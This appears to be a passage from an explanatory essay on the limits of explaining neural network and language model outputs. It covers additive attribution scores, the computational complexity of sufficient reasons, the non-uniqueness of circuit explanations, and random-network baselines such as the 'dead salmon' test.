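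Leemann and colleagues proved that additive scores can't exactly match a transformer's behaviour on every text up to some length. They conclude that such scores can't describe the behaviour accurately, which is a stronger claim than they proved. A sum can still be a fair approximation for edits to one prompt. For example, the additive formula of Lauziere and colleagues accounted for about three quarters of the variation in their tests.

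As an alternative, they give each word a value v and an importance s:

output = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose "perfect" has a value of 2 and an importance of 2, and "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of −1. The output is 2 for "perfect" alone, 1 for "the" alone and about 1.95 for both. Adding "the" to "perfect" lowers the output slightly, even though the value of "the" is positive. A formula that adds a fixed amount for each word could not produce these three outputs unless it also had a large starting value, and it would then give wrong outputs for longer texts.

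When the researchers removed up to ten random words from a sentence, this formula predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the next best method. But in a test of choosing which words to delete, it only tied with SHAP on average. One score per word may therefore be good enough for ranking words, even if it predicts the effects of edits poorly. Most of these tests used models that classify reviews rather than write answers.

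### The cost of finding the smallest reason

Some explanations exist but may take too long to find. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a model to reject papers. An author might learn that the model rejected a paper because it had more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. These two facts are a sufficient reason, meaning a set of inputs that guarantees the model's answer whatever the other inputs are.

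In the Dallas prompt, "capital" and "Dallas" would be a sufficient reason for "Austin" if the model gave that answer whatever tokens filled the other eight positions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ ways to fill those positions. Delta debugging is much easier, because it only checks that the model still gives the same answer after the removals it tries.

Barceló and colleagues compared how hard several such questions are for different kinds of model:

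| Question | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In a linear model, an engineer can rank the inputs by how much each could change the total, then keep inputs from the top of the ranking until the rest can't reverse the answer.

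No polynomial-time algorithm can answer these questions for every neural network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For the first question, one run of the network can confirm that a change reverses the answer, but finding such a change may be hard. For the second, a single counterexample shows that a set is not sufficient, while proving that it is sufficient requires ruling out every possible counterexample. The third is probably harder still, since checking one candidate set means solving the second. These theorems apply to networks with inputs of 0 or 1 and a simple type of neuron. They do not cover transformers, although transformers contain similar neurons.

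Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the computational complexity of finding circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites their work for the claim that listing all possible circuits in a complex model is intractable. Even the 257 neurons that Arora and colleagues picked out for the Dallas prompt have about 2 × 10⁷⁷ subsets. A large number of candidates doesn't prove that a search is hard, because an algorithm may be able to skip most of them. Complexity theorists have to show that no algorithm can do so in every case.

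A typical proof of hardness concerns methods that must work in every case, and it shows that a network can encode a difficult logic puzzle. Training may rarely produce such networks, but the proof doesn't establish how common they are or show that trained models are easy to explain.

Programmers use slicers even though, as Weiser proved, no algorithm can always find the smallest slice. An engineer can similarly accept a small set of words that may not be the smallest, or one that nearly always determines the answer. Barceló and colleagues show that counting exactly how many completions lead to a given answer is extremely hard, even for a linear model. But if the model answers "Austin" for all of 300 randomly chosen completions, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of completions change the answer. This applies only to the kind of completions she sampled, and if she filled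 them in with random tokens, they would mostly be nonsense.

### Several mechanisms can pass the same tests

Even with unlimited time, an engineer might find more than one explanation that passes all her tests. Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained one with two layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, the same pattern as "never" and "fails" in the film review. A network could produce the same outputs through different steps, computing either "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

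One way to explain such a network is to find a circuit that works by itself and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. On average, each had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Another way is to start with a possible algorithm and look for neurons that could implement it. The researchers tested the match by swapping activations between runs, much as Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California". They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching them to the network.

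The problem was worse in larger networks. With the circuit-first approach, the median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had just one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks.

In these counts, two explanations are incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. An engineer who only wants to know whether a model infers the state before the capital might not care which neurons do it. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

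A better test can sometimes distinguish between candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A gives the same output as the model for both inputs, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But if an engineer forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, while the circuit with only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both A and B matches the model in every case, including these interventions. But in a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible mechanisms.

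Researchers on causal abstraction have tried to define when a network implements a simpler algorithm. Their basic requirement is that changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Méloux and colleagues think this requirement could rule out many rival explanations if it were applied in full. Researchers would then have to account for every part of the network's state and give a causal reason for leaving anything out, which the swapping test does not require.

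But a match may depend too much on how researchers translate between the network and the algorithm. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing causal-abstraction methods can generally produce explanations even for random networks. A flexible enough translation can supply structure that the network doesn't have. Researchers therefore need to limit the translations they allow and justify those limits.

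Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected that a method from this field could activate pathways that a model doesn't normally use. As Méloux and colleagues recount, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues answered that people can still use the explanations to predict and control the model. That is a good defence if the engineer wants to change an answer, but it helps less if she wants to know which steps led from a word to an answer the model has already given.

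### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many places that some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews similar results for neural networks, including the work on sparse autoencoders and untrained transformers. Highlights meant to show which parts of an image influenced a model can still look sensible after researchers randomise the model's weights. In a new experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google, the researchers trained small programs called probes to tell from the model's activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable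 from those for the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

The paper proposes this comparison as a general test. The engineer applies her method to the real model and to B randomised ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Some findings pass this test. Probes for parts of speech did better on the middle layers of the trained BERT than on random ones, and the last layers of a small Pythia model contained more information about the location of places than randomised layers did. However, the trained models' advantage over random networks was much smaller than their advantage over guessing, because the words' embeddings already contain much of this information.

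The paper itself says that passing the test is only a minimal requirement. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and several mechanisms can all beat a random network. The choice of comparison matters too. A model with random weights wouldn't answer "Austin", so comparing it with the real one would reveal little about the "Texas" step. It might be more informative to suppress random groups of features that match the "Texas" group in size and strength, and count how often this changes the answer in the same way. For other findings, the paper suggests randomising only part of the model, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version. Several of these checks take very little computation.

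### Sorting the limits

The limits on explaining a prompt have different causes, so they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a class of methods | A complete and linear score can't answer every question about an input | Another method or a more specific question |
| No access to a closed model | A developer who rents a model can't see its activations | A decision by the supplier |
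| Cost | Testing every group of words takes too many runs | Approximation, better algorithms or more computation |
| What a person can take in | A circuit has hundreds of interacting neurons | A simpler explanation that leaves out detail |

The lack of access is not mathematical, and it affects only outside developers. Suppliers could give them attribution scores without publishing the weights.

The amount of computation needed varies more. A developer who needs 1,760 runs to test one word may only need a larger budget, but no budget would cover testing all 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ subsets of a 5,000-word prompt. For that, she would have to ask a narrower question or accept an approximation. Complexity theorems make it unlikely that anyone will find a fast, exact method that works for every network, but methods that work well on ordinary models remain possible.

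The evidence for a limit on what people can take in comes from psychology rather than mathematical proof. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a few interacting parts. AI systems can summarise larger mechanisms, but someone has to check that the summary kept the parts that mattered.
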